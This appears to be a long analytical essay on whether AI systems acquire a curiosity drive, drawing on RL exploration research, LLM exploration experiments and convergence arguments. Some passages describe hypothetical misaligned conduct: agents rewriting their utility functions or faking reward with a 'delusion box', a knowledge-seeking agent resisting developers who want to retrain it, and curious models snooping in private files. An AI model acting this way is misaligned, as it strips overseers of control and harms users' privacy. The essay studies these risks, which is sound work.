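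Later methods are more selective. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a method that gives a novelty bonus only to correct answers whose reasoning would have been unlikely to come from a frozen copy of the model made before reinforcement learning. With the bonus, the model answered 36% of a set of hard olympiad problems correctly at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 29% without the bonus and 23% before reinforcement learning. *CURIO* (2026) describes a method that keeps training a model while it works on a single open-ended problem. A second network predicts how the model's internal state will change, and the model receives a bonus where the prediction is wrong.

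Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object to calling such methods curiosity. They argue that a bonus like that of Dai and colleagues rewards a model for varying its own output, regardless of how the world responds to the model's actions. They define a curious agent as one that predicts its environment, improves those predictions over time, chooses actions because it expects to learn from them, and keeps what it has learned after its context is gone. A few experimental systems meet these conditions. Amayuelas and colleagues think most current agents do not, because these agents only sample in different ways from a fixed network.

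The objection matters for forecasts about what models will want, because a model trained to give unusual proofs might become more original without becoming more inclined to open a file it doesn't need. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), an overview of these methods, also treats it as an open question whether they reliably detect meaningful novelty. However, the last of the four conditions is stricter than a terminal drive requires, since a person with severe amnesia can still want to know what is in a box.

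A bonus for consulting outside sources is closer to animal curiosity. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model that can look things up in textbooks. A correct solution earns extra reward if the model successfully consulted a textbook at least once, and this bonus shrinks as training goes on. Another part of the method gives less credit to lookups that did not help. The developers wanted the model to use textbooks when they were useful, so they wrote the reward to discourage reading for its own sake.

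### Whether learning needs such a term

Byrnes, who compares training to learning within a lifetime, expects developers to write the reward functions of advanced AI by hand, and to include curiosity because they will find that learning in a complex environment doesn't work well without it. He agrees that a huge blind search over reward functions would probably produce a curiosity term too, as he thinks evolution did. Developers already add curiosity to the reward when training AI on games such as Montezuma's Revenge.

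Byrnes thinks a curiosity drive is bad for safety. A curious AI might hesitate to rescue someone from a burning house because it also wanted to see how people behave in a fire. He thinks the drive is probably essential early in reinforcement learning, but that developers could plausibly turn it off once the AI was intelligent enough to seek information as a means to its other goals.

The results from games support him, since the agents in the Doom maze never reached a distant vest without the bonus. The results from language models support him much less. The search agent in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* did better without a bonus. With one, it could answer four more questions of the hardest kind but could no longer answer three others. Agents trained across many related games have also learned to explore without a bonus.

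Pretraining may explain the difference. The Doom agent started with random movements and had to find its first reward by chance. A pretrained language model can already try many approaches to a problem and sometimes succeeds by chance, so the bonus helps it less. Byrnes's forecast may still hold for systems that learn mainly from their own experience, or for tasks so new that human writing contains no useful approach. Those cases are closer to what he had in mind than a model trained on the internet.

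### What remains when the bonus stops

An agent trained with a novelty bonus, or any other reward, doesn't necessarily come to want that reward. Whether the bonus produces a curiosity drive depends on what the training updates strengthened. Unlike most rewards, the bonus for a particular object fades as the object becomes familiar, so training can't reward an attachment to that object for long. But a tendency to approach whatever is new keeps earning the bonus, so training somewhat favors a general drive.

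Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with the curiosity bonus as its only reward, then froze its parameters and tested it on other levels. It covered an average distance of 711 on the first level and 319 on the third. An agent trained from scratch on the third level, with the bonus, covered 12. On the second level, which has night-time scenery, the frozen agent covered 32.

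The frozen agent kept exploring even though its parameters were fixed and the bonus could no longer affect it. But levels in this game run from left to right, so an agent that had only learned to run right and jump would also have covered a lot of ground. Langosco and colleagues' coin agent learned to move right in a similar way. The poor result on the second level suggests that the Mario agent's skills depended on familiar scenery, which would be surprising if it had learned to seek novelty for its own sake.

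When training continued on the third level with only the curiosity reward, the average distance fell from 319 to 98. The agent kept reaching a point it couldn't pass, and everything before that point was already familiar, so it received almost no bonus and further updates gradually degraded its behaviour. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom. The agent had kept exploring without the bonus when its parameters were fixed, but it lost the habit when training continued without a useful reward. Released language models usually have fixed parameters too, so a habit instilled by a bonus could last in them.

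If developers reduce the bonus before training ends, as Dai and colleagues did, the remaining training could remove the habit of exploring where it lowers reward. Training would not push against the habit where exploring doesn't lower reward, as with spare steps in a software task. To keep exploring after release, the agent also needs some way to recognise what is new. Random network distillation compares each image with everything the agent has seen in training, but the agent has no access to that comparison after release. A language model can at least use its context to identify which files it has already opened.

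Burda and colleagues trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge with a bonus for novelty. Once it had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, the agent often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. The researchers suggest that dangerous moments stayed novel because they were rare in its experience. The bonus was still part of its training, so the behaviour does not show that the agent valued novelty for itself. An experiment could settle this by training two copies of an agent, one with the bonus and one without, then removing the bonus and comparing how much reward each copy gives up for useless information.

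### Copying curious people

A model can also copy curiosity from people during pretraining. People often write about their curiosity in diaries, scientific papers and long arguments about trivia. A model that predicts their writing well has to predict what a curious person will ask next, including questions that turn out not to be useful. It can learn this pattern even if it has never benefited from gaining information.

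Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has proposed an account of how such patterns end up in an assistant, which it calls the persona selection model. Pretraining teaches a network to imitate many kinds of character, and later training picks out and refines one of them, the assistant. In simplified form, the network's next piece of text follows

P(text | context) = Σ_c P(c | context) × P(text | c, context),

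where c ranges over characters. Further training changes how likely each character is, as well as how each one behaves.

Suppose a network gives 10% probability to an inquisitive assistant and 90% to an incurious one. The inquisitive assistant asks a follow-up question 60% of the time and the incurious one 20% of the time. By Bayes's theorem, each training example with a follow-up question triples the odds that the assistant is inquisitive. Five such examples would raise the odds from 1:9 to 27:1, or a probability of about 96%. Gradient descent does not follow this rule exactly, but it could move a network in the same direction.

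If training a model to ask questions makes it adopt an inquisitive character, it would also pick up that character's other habits. People who ask many questions may also snoop more, so a model trained only to ask questions in conversation might start to read files it doesn't need. Emergent misalignment looks like a harmful version of the same process.

Some developers deliberately try to make their models curious. In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude, Anthropic lists curiosity among the traits it wants the model to have. Developers can reinforce such traits through character training, which rewards responses that fit a chosen personality. A model can earn that reward by writing in a curious way, which may or may not make it seek information when nobody is reading its answers.

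Curiosity copied from people could still be a terminal drive, meaning that the model seeks information for its own sake. People investigate useless things, so a model that imitates them faithfully will too, and it may keep doing so when the information doesn't help with its task. It would have learned the drive from people, so information need not have been useful in its own training. Evolution would have contributed to the model's curiosity through human writing, not through any similarity between natural selection and gradient descent.

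### How models explore in practice

If models copied human curiosity well, they should explore somewhat like people. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, compared models with people in Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. The game has 720 elements, and players start with four. In 500 attempts, people discovered 42 on average. The language model GPT-4o discovered 35, two versions of Llama 3.1 discovered 25 and 9, and the reasoning model o1 discovered 177.

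Pan and colleagues separated two motives for trying a combination. Uncertainty favours elements a player has rarely used, and empowerment favours elements that open up many further combinations. "Human", for example, leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. People used both motives, while the models other than o1 relied mainly on uncertainty. In the larger Llama model, signals related to uncertainty and to the final choice appeared in the first two layers, but the signal for empowerment was strongest at layer 72. The researchers infer that the model makes its choice before it has processed empowerment.

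That result concerns skill more than motive, because the instructions told every player to discover new elements. It also comes from old models, and o1's score suggests that longer reasoning can remove the weakness. Some of that score may reflect recipes for the game in o1's pretraining data.

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, came closer to testing motive. In each of 144 attempts, players chose which of six potions to brew and then guessed its recipe. They then took a surprise test on all the recipes, though nobody had offered them anything extra for learning. The 175 human participants gradually explored and learned to make different potions. Most of the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, either found one recipe and kept using it or did surprisingly badly.

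A player with a strong curiosity drive would have tried other potions after mastering one. But the models may have treated repeated success as the aim of the game, which would hide a weak drive. Letting them reason step by step helped only a little, and so did telling two of them to respond like the university students in the original study. The same group later had GPT-5.4 play the on-screen version that people had used and reached the same conclusion.

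Other tests are consistent with this. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed agents in simulated environments without a task, and the open-source models explored little. A separate model then attempted tasks using what they had found, and poor exploration sometimes made it perform worse than it did with no information. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning. They acted on these intentions according to simple measures, such as how often they chose rarer options, but a stronger intention to explore was not associated with learning more. Overall, the models tended to avoid uncertainty and stay close to options they already knew.

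Models may therefore have learned the language of curiosity from people more reliably than the behaviour. Writing records people's questions and conclusions better than the time they spent exploring, so models have fewer examples of exploration to copy. However, these experiments mostly measure how well models explore, so they don't rule out curiosity in models that explore poorly.

### Why a curious model would prove little

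If a new chatbot gave up real resources for useless information, that would support the narrow forecast that models acquire a curiosity drive. It would hardly support the reason given for the forecast, which is that training turns a useful means into an end. If human writing, character training and bonuses would make 80% of chatbots curious anyway, finding a curious one multiplies the odds that this reason is correct by at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. That would raise a 50% probability to at most about 56%.

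The three possible sources of curiosity leave different traces. Curiosity that comes from a reward bonus should be absent in a copy of the model trained without the bonus. Curiosity copied from people should already be present after pretraining, and it should weaken when the model plays a bored clerk. If a model explores for its own sake because exploration was useful in training, the drive should be stronger in models whose training tasks rewarded exploration, and it should also appear in agents that have never seen human writing. Small agents trained from scratch in mazes and games are therefore a cleaner test of the inference from evolved curiosity to AI drives than chatbots are, although their motives are harder to interpret.

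## Whether a capable mind needs a drive to know

Writers on AI disagree about whether curiosity is convergent, meaning that capable minds with very different origins and goals would all tend to develop it. If it is, models will probably become curious however little their training resembles evolution. If it isn't, a model that acquires a curiosity drive in training may not keep it as it becomes more capable, because a stronger mind may not need a drive that helps a weak learner.

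### Curiosity without the feeling

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind can investigate things without delighting in discovery, because it can estimate what information is worth and seek it for that reason. They are responding to an imagined argument for convergence, which holds that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would add this delight to itself if it lacked it, since it would otherwise never investigate anything.

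The hard cases are those where nobody can tell in advance how the information would be useful. Someone who digs up an odd-looking patch of soil out of curiosity might find buried treasure that a calculation of foreseeable benefits would have missed. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that human curiosity is already selective. People get very curious about a squawk from the bathroom, slightly curious about discoloured ground, and not at all curious about whether their hand is still attached in the morning. Evolution tuned these reactions to what tended to be useful. A mind that doesn't feel curiosity could study past cases in which information proved useful for unexpected reasons. It might then adopt a policy of always investigating squawks but digging up odd soil only when that takes little effort, and revise the policy as results came in.

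They also doubt that human curiosity is the best guide to useful knowledge. For a long time, people were satisfied with an angry thunder god as the explanation for lightning. The mathematical explanation is far more useful, but it often bores students today. Human curiosity is much older than physics, and natural selection has not had time to adjust it.

A mind that values novelty for its own sake and one that explores only to serve other goals would differ most when little was left to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies of resources. It might use up a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe. Once it expected almost no improvement from further tasting, it would make the best recipe forever and never try another. The novelty-seeking mind would keep trying new ones.

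This argument is convincing as a case that a mind can investigate the world without a curiosity drive, but less so as a forecast that AIs will lack one. Yudkowsky and Soares consider pure calculation the most likely method for a superintelligence, but not a guaranteed one. They are more confident that AIs won't care about human-style curiosity. They concede that language models may mix instrumental strategies into their terminal values, and they add in a footnote that an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own desires related to information. They also imagine an AI that wants code to use memory elegantly because training instilled this desire when it served a goal the AI has since outgrown.

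These concessions are compatible with the forecast that models will acquire a curiosity drive. A model's drive for information could be quite unlike the human feeling of curiosity and still persist when the information is useless. The case against convergence is therefore only an argument against inferring curiosity from capability, and it leaves open which drives training instils.

### How a weak learner gets there

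A reader of Soares's 2023 essay *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* accepted that a superintelligence could arrive at curious behaviour through planning, but asked how it would become superintelligent. A curiosity drive adds to a learner's reward signal and lets it improve through free play, so the reader expected powerful AIs to have one unless developers work hard to avoid it.

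A simple example shows when this objection is strong. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with four options of which one is right, and the only reward comes at the end. A learner that chose at random would need about 4²⁰ attempts, or roughly a trillion, to earn its first reward. If the learner also got a novelty bonus for reaching each new stage, and could practise one step at a time, it would need about four tries per step, or 80 in all. A drive to seek novelty is therefore close to essential for a learner that starts from nothing. It is only convenient for a pretrained model that already picks the right option 90% of the time, since that model would succeed in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its attempts without any bonus.

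Byrnes takes an intermediate view. He expects an AI to need the drive only early in training, after which developers might switch it off. In an online discussion, someone worried that an AI without curiosity would fail to update its decisions when circumstances changed and might, for example, overlook a fire hose in a burning building. Byrnes compared this to the claim that a chess program needs an innate desire to keep its queen. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, had no such desire, but it learned from experience and from looking ahead that losing the queen is usually bad. Byrnes argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI could likewise notice that it was missing useful information and correct for this. He added that people sometimes read an extremely boring book because they need what is in it, even though they would be more curious to do something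 else.

The chess example is good evidence that a learner can discover the value of a useful means by itself. It is weaker evidence about exploration, because AlphaZero's engineers built that in by writing a term into its search that favoured moves it had rarely examined and by adding random noise to its choices in training. AlphaZero therefore fits Byrnes's whole view better than it fits the claim that a learner never needs help to explore.

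### Curiosity and control as general solutions

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, has argued that curiosity and empowerment, a related drive for control, are nearly unavoidable in an AI with general abilities. The real world has no running score as an Atari game does, so a learner needs a reward signal of its own. More knowledge and control make almost any long-term goal easier to reach, so rewarding a learner directly for gaining them guides it well, whatever its final goal.

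Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. If A is the agent's action and S′ the later state of the world, it is the highest value the agent can achieve of

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A),

where H is uncertainty in bits. An agent that can reliably reach any of eight rooms has an empowerment of 3 bits, and one locked in a single room has none. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes an agent with a reward of this type, which is proportional to the agent's control over its own sensors.

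Byrnes and Cannell agree that both humans and advanced AIs will have some drive like this, at least early on, but they disagree about where it would lead. Byrnes thinks that a purely curious agent might ignore the world and spend forever mentally running Rule 110, a very simple program that generates endlessly complex patterns. He suspects that human curiosity becomes useful only because people also have an inborn tendency to pay attention to other people and to speech. Cannell replies that a reward for empowerment seems to avoid this problem, because watching those patterns gives the agent no control over the world. Byrnes doubts that empowerment has to be a separate drive, because an agent that understands the world can work out that control would be useful.

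Byrnes's point also applies to curiosity. If knowledge helps with almost every goal, an agent that can plan has a reason to seek it without a drive to know. Cannell's argument therefore explains why a learner that can't yet plan would benefit from the drive, but not why a capable mind would still need it. Cannell says that designers should use such motivation to get learning started, not as an AI's only or final goal. His claim that nothing else can solve the problem of rare rewards is also too strong, since agents trained across many related games have learned to explore without a bonus for exploring.

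### Learners that share what they find

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, which he also posted as a comment under Soares's essay, that curiosity emerges only in certain combinations of agent and environment. The environment must be too unpredictable for evolution or training to fix the right response in advance, but not so random that learning is useless. The agent must be able to remember what it learns and act on it, which a plant cannot do. It must also live long enough for learning to be worthwhile, which Branwen connects with the greater curiosity of the young.

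*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) includes a task that isolates the need for memory. An agent has to follow an invisible path to a goal, and a step off the path sends it back to the start, though the path stays the same. Only an agent with memory can learn from these falls. If the path had ten steps with two possible directions at each, an agent that remembered its mistakes would fall about five times before reaching the goal, while one that forgot them would have to guess all ten steps correctly in a single attempt, a 1 in 1,024 chance.

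Some agents in Rentschler and Roberts's grid tests found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring. This fits Branwen's view that exploration depends on reward, since an agent with a strong curiosity drive would have kept exploring. But shorter routes earned more reward in this task, so further exploration might still have been useful.

Branwen mainly argues that AIs can escape limits that every animal faces. A kitten has to play because an adult cat can't copy its hunting skills into the kitten's brain. The developers of a robot cat could copy a trained network into every new body, and it would adapt to small differences between bodies within seconds or minutes. Robots can also pool their experience, while people can share only the small part of theirs that they can put into words.

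Pooling experience can make even crude exploration effective. Suppose a robot can take 500 different actions, makes 1,000 choices a day, and picks at random in 1% of them. It makes ten random choices a day, so it randomly tries any particular action about once every 50 days. A fleet of 10,000 such robots makes 100,000 random choices a day and tries each action about 200 times. If developers train a shared network on all the results, every robot benefits, although none sought information.

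A more efficient method makes each robot look incurious. Suppose the shared data give one route a 70% chance of being the best and another a 30% chance. Developers could send 700 of 1,000 robots down the first route and 300 down the second, each acting as if it were certain. The robots would never stop to check, and some would fail badly, but the shared network would learn from all of them. Branwen adds that people have already explored a great deal, including through many foolish stunts on video, so a network that learns from their records may need to explore less itself.

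Pooling works only for knowledge that carries over from one copy to another. A model that starts work in an unfamiliar company's files can't learn from other copies how that company has arranged them, so it has to explore them itself. Branwen's argument covers such cases, because training across many varied tasks can teach a network to investigate each new one efficiently. He writes that such a network might look curious while placing no intrinsic value on information.

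Branwen's argument also assumes that training produces only what is useful for reward. The agent that collected keys it could not use is a counterexample, because training on mazes where keys were scarce gave it a habit that continued after it stopped being useful. His conditions predict where exploration will be worth learning, but they are less useful for predicting whether a network that has learned to explore will stop at the right point.

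### Whether a curious mind would give up its curiosity

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with a crude drive to investigate could decide to replace it with a calculation that serves the same purpose using fewer resources. An AI's resources are finite, so it can get more of whatever it wants by not wasting them on useless puzzles.

Another argument by Yudkowsky and Soares suggests that an AI with curiosity might keep it. They imagine an AI that wants only to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible and considers turning itself into a mind that pursues happiness. It correctly predicts that it would be happy and would never want to change back. But it judges the change by what it wants now, and it declines because it would make fewer cubes. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake could likewise keep its curiosity because it foresaw making fewer discoveries without it. Yudkowsky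 and Soares allow for this in a footnote, where they limit the pressure for efficiency to AIs that don't already prefer to seek information in an emotional way.

Which argument applies depends on whether the AI values what its drive makes it do. Suppose an AI with an urge to investigate will complete 90 tasks and make 20 useless discoveries, but without the urge would complete 100 tasks and make none. If it values each useless discovery as much as c tasks, keeping the urge is worth 90 + 20c and removing it is worth 100, so it removes the urge if c is less than 0.5. An AI with c = 1 would therefore refuse to give up the urge, while one with c = 0 would be like a person who feels an urge to read other people's letters and would gladly be rid of it.

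Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, gave this reasoning a mathematical form. In their model, an agent can choose at every step which utility function it will have at the next. Let uₜ be its utility function now, hₖ everything that has happened by step k, and γ a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later steps. What they call a realistic agent values a plan at

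E[Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ)],

and it takes into account that its future self will act on whatever goals it then has. They proved that an agent that plans optimally in this way never makes a change that would lead it to act worse by its original standard. If that standard includes discovery, the agent will go on pursuing discovery.

The result is different for an agent that judges each future moment by the goals it will have at that moment. Everitt and colleagues call this agent hedonistic and proved that it does best by changing its utility function to one that gives everything the maximum score. In their example, an agent playing chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it do this, and it then has no reason to win. A curious agent of this type would make itself perfectly satisfied with whatever it saw and would then have no reason to investigate.

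Everitt and colleagues also discuss exploration that an agent doesn't value. Designers sometimes make agents try random actions so that they don't get stuck with a false picture of the world. Exploring this way usually lowers the agent's expected utility, so a realistic agent might rewrite itself to stop. The replacement argument therefore holds for a habit or urge that the agent's own standard doesn't support, but not for curiosity that is part of the standard.

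An agent that values discovery might still replace the crude liking for surprise that training gave it, because that liking can keep it watching a flickering screen, where it discovers nothing. It would discover more by calculating which investigations would teach it most. After the change it would no longer have the original drive, but it would still be curious and no less willing to give up other things for knowledge.

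Real networks may not have a single utility function, and they certainly don't plan perfectly. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow studied what to expect of an agent whose desires are unknown. Even if the desires are chosen at random, instrumental rationality biases the agent toward preserving them. This bias is weaker than the guarantee in the proof, but it also makes an agent that desires discovery more likely to keep that desire.

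Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has. If a curious AI gives up its goal of discovery on Monday and ignores an interesting puzzle on Tuesday, it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has on Tuesday.

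In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic gave the example of Marian, who starts painting a wall blue on Monday. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argued that if she doesn't press it, she makes a mistake on Monday, because she knowingly prevents something she wants at that moment. This seems right for any agent that, like Marian, cares now about what happens later. A co-author of the paper stressed in the same discussion that the paper's argument doesn't predict that AIs will change their goals. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a curious AI could give up its curiosity without being irrational, not that it would.

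### Whether curiosity would make AI safer

Some people hope that a curious AI would want to keep humans around because it would have so many questions about them. Soares rejects this hope in a footnote, saying that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. One possible reason, which he doesn't give, is that the novelty bonus for a particular thing shrinks as an agent learns to predict it. An AI with a similar drive would lose interest in people as it came to understand them.

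Interest in people is also different from concern for them. A biologist fascinated by beetles may still kill them and pin them to a board. An AI that wanted to know how people behave in a disaster might learn more by causing one than by preventing it. Byrnes and Cannell disagree about much else, but both regard curiosity as unsafe in an AI with no other motives to restrain it.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, makes a more technical case for curiosity. It considers what ideal agents would do with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. An agent designed to maximize reward would use the box to show itself the maximum reward forever. If it expected to get half the maximum without the box, it would start using the box by the time it was two-thirds sure that the box existed. An agent designed to predict its observations correctly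 would use the box to make them predictable.

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent has the utility function

u(h) = −ρ(h),

where ρ(h) is the total probability that the agent originally gave to all the possible worlds that still fit its history h. Its utility rises as it rules out more worlds. Observations that it has made up itself can't tell it which world it is in, so it has a reason to avoid the box and study its real surroundings. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited to artificial general intelligence. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that their arguments are not complete proofs and that such an agent has a very specialised utility function, whereas people will want AIs for many other purposes.

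The conclusion also depends on what counts as success. Ring and Orseau show that the agent would learn about the world as designed, but nothing in that design protects the people it learns about. They add that the agent would try to prevent its surroundings from modifying its code, since it needs to stay intelligent to keep learning. Those surroundings would include developers who wanted to correct or retrain it.

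An AI without a curiosity drive could still do harm, because it may read private files when they would help with its task. A curiosity drive adds a reason to read files that wouldn't help. Developers do want an AI to find out what people want when its instructions are unclear, but it can do that to get the task right, without any interest in information for its own sake.
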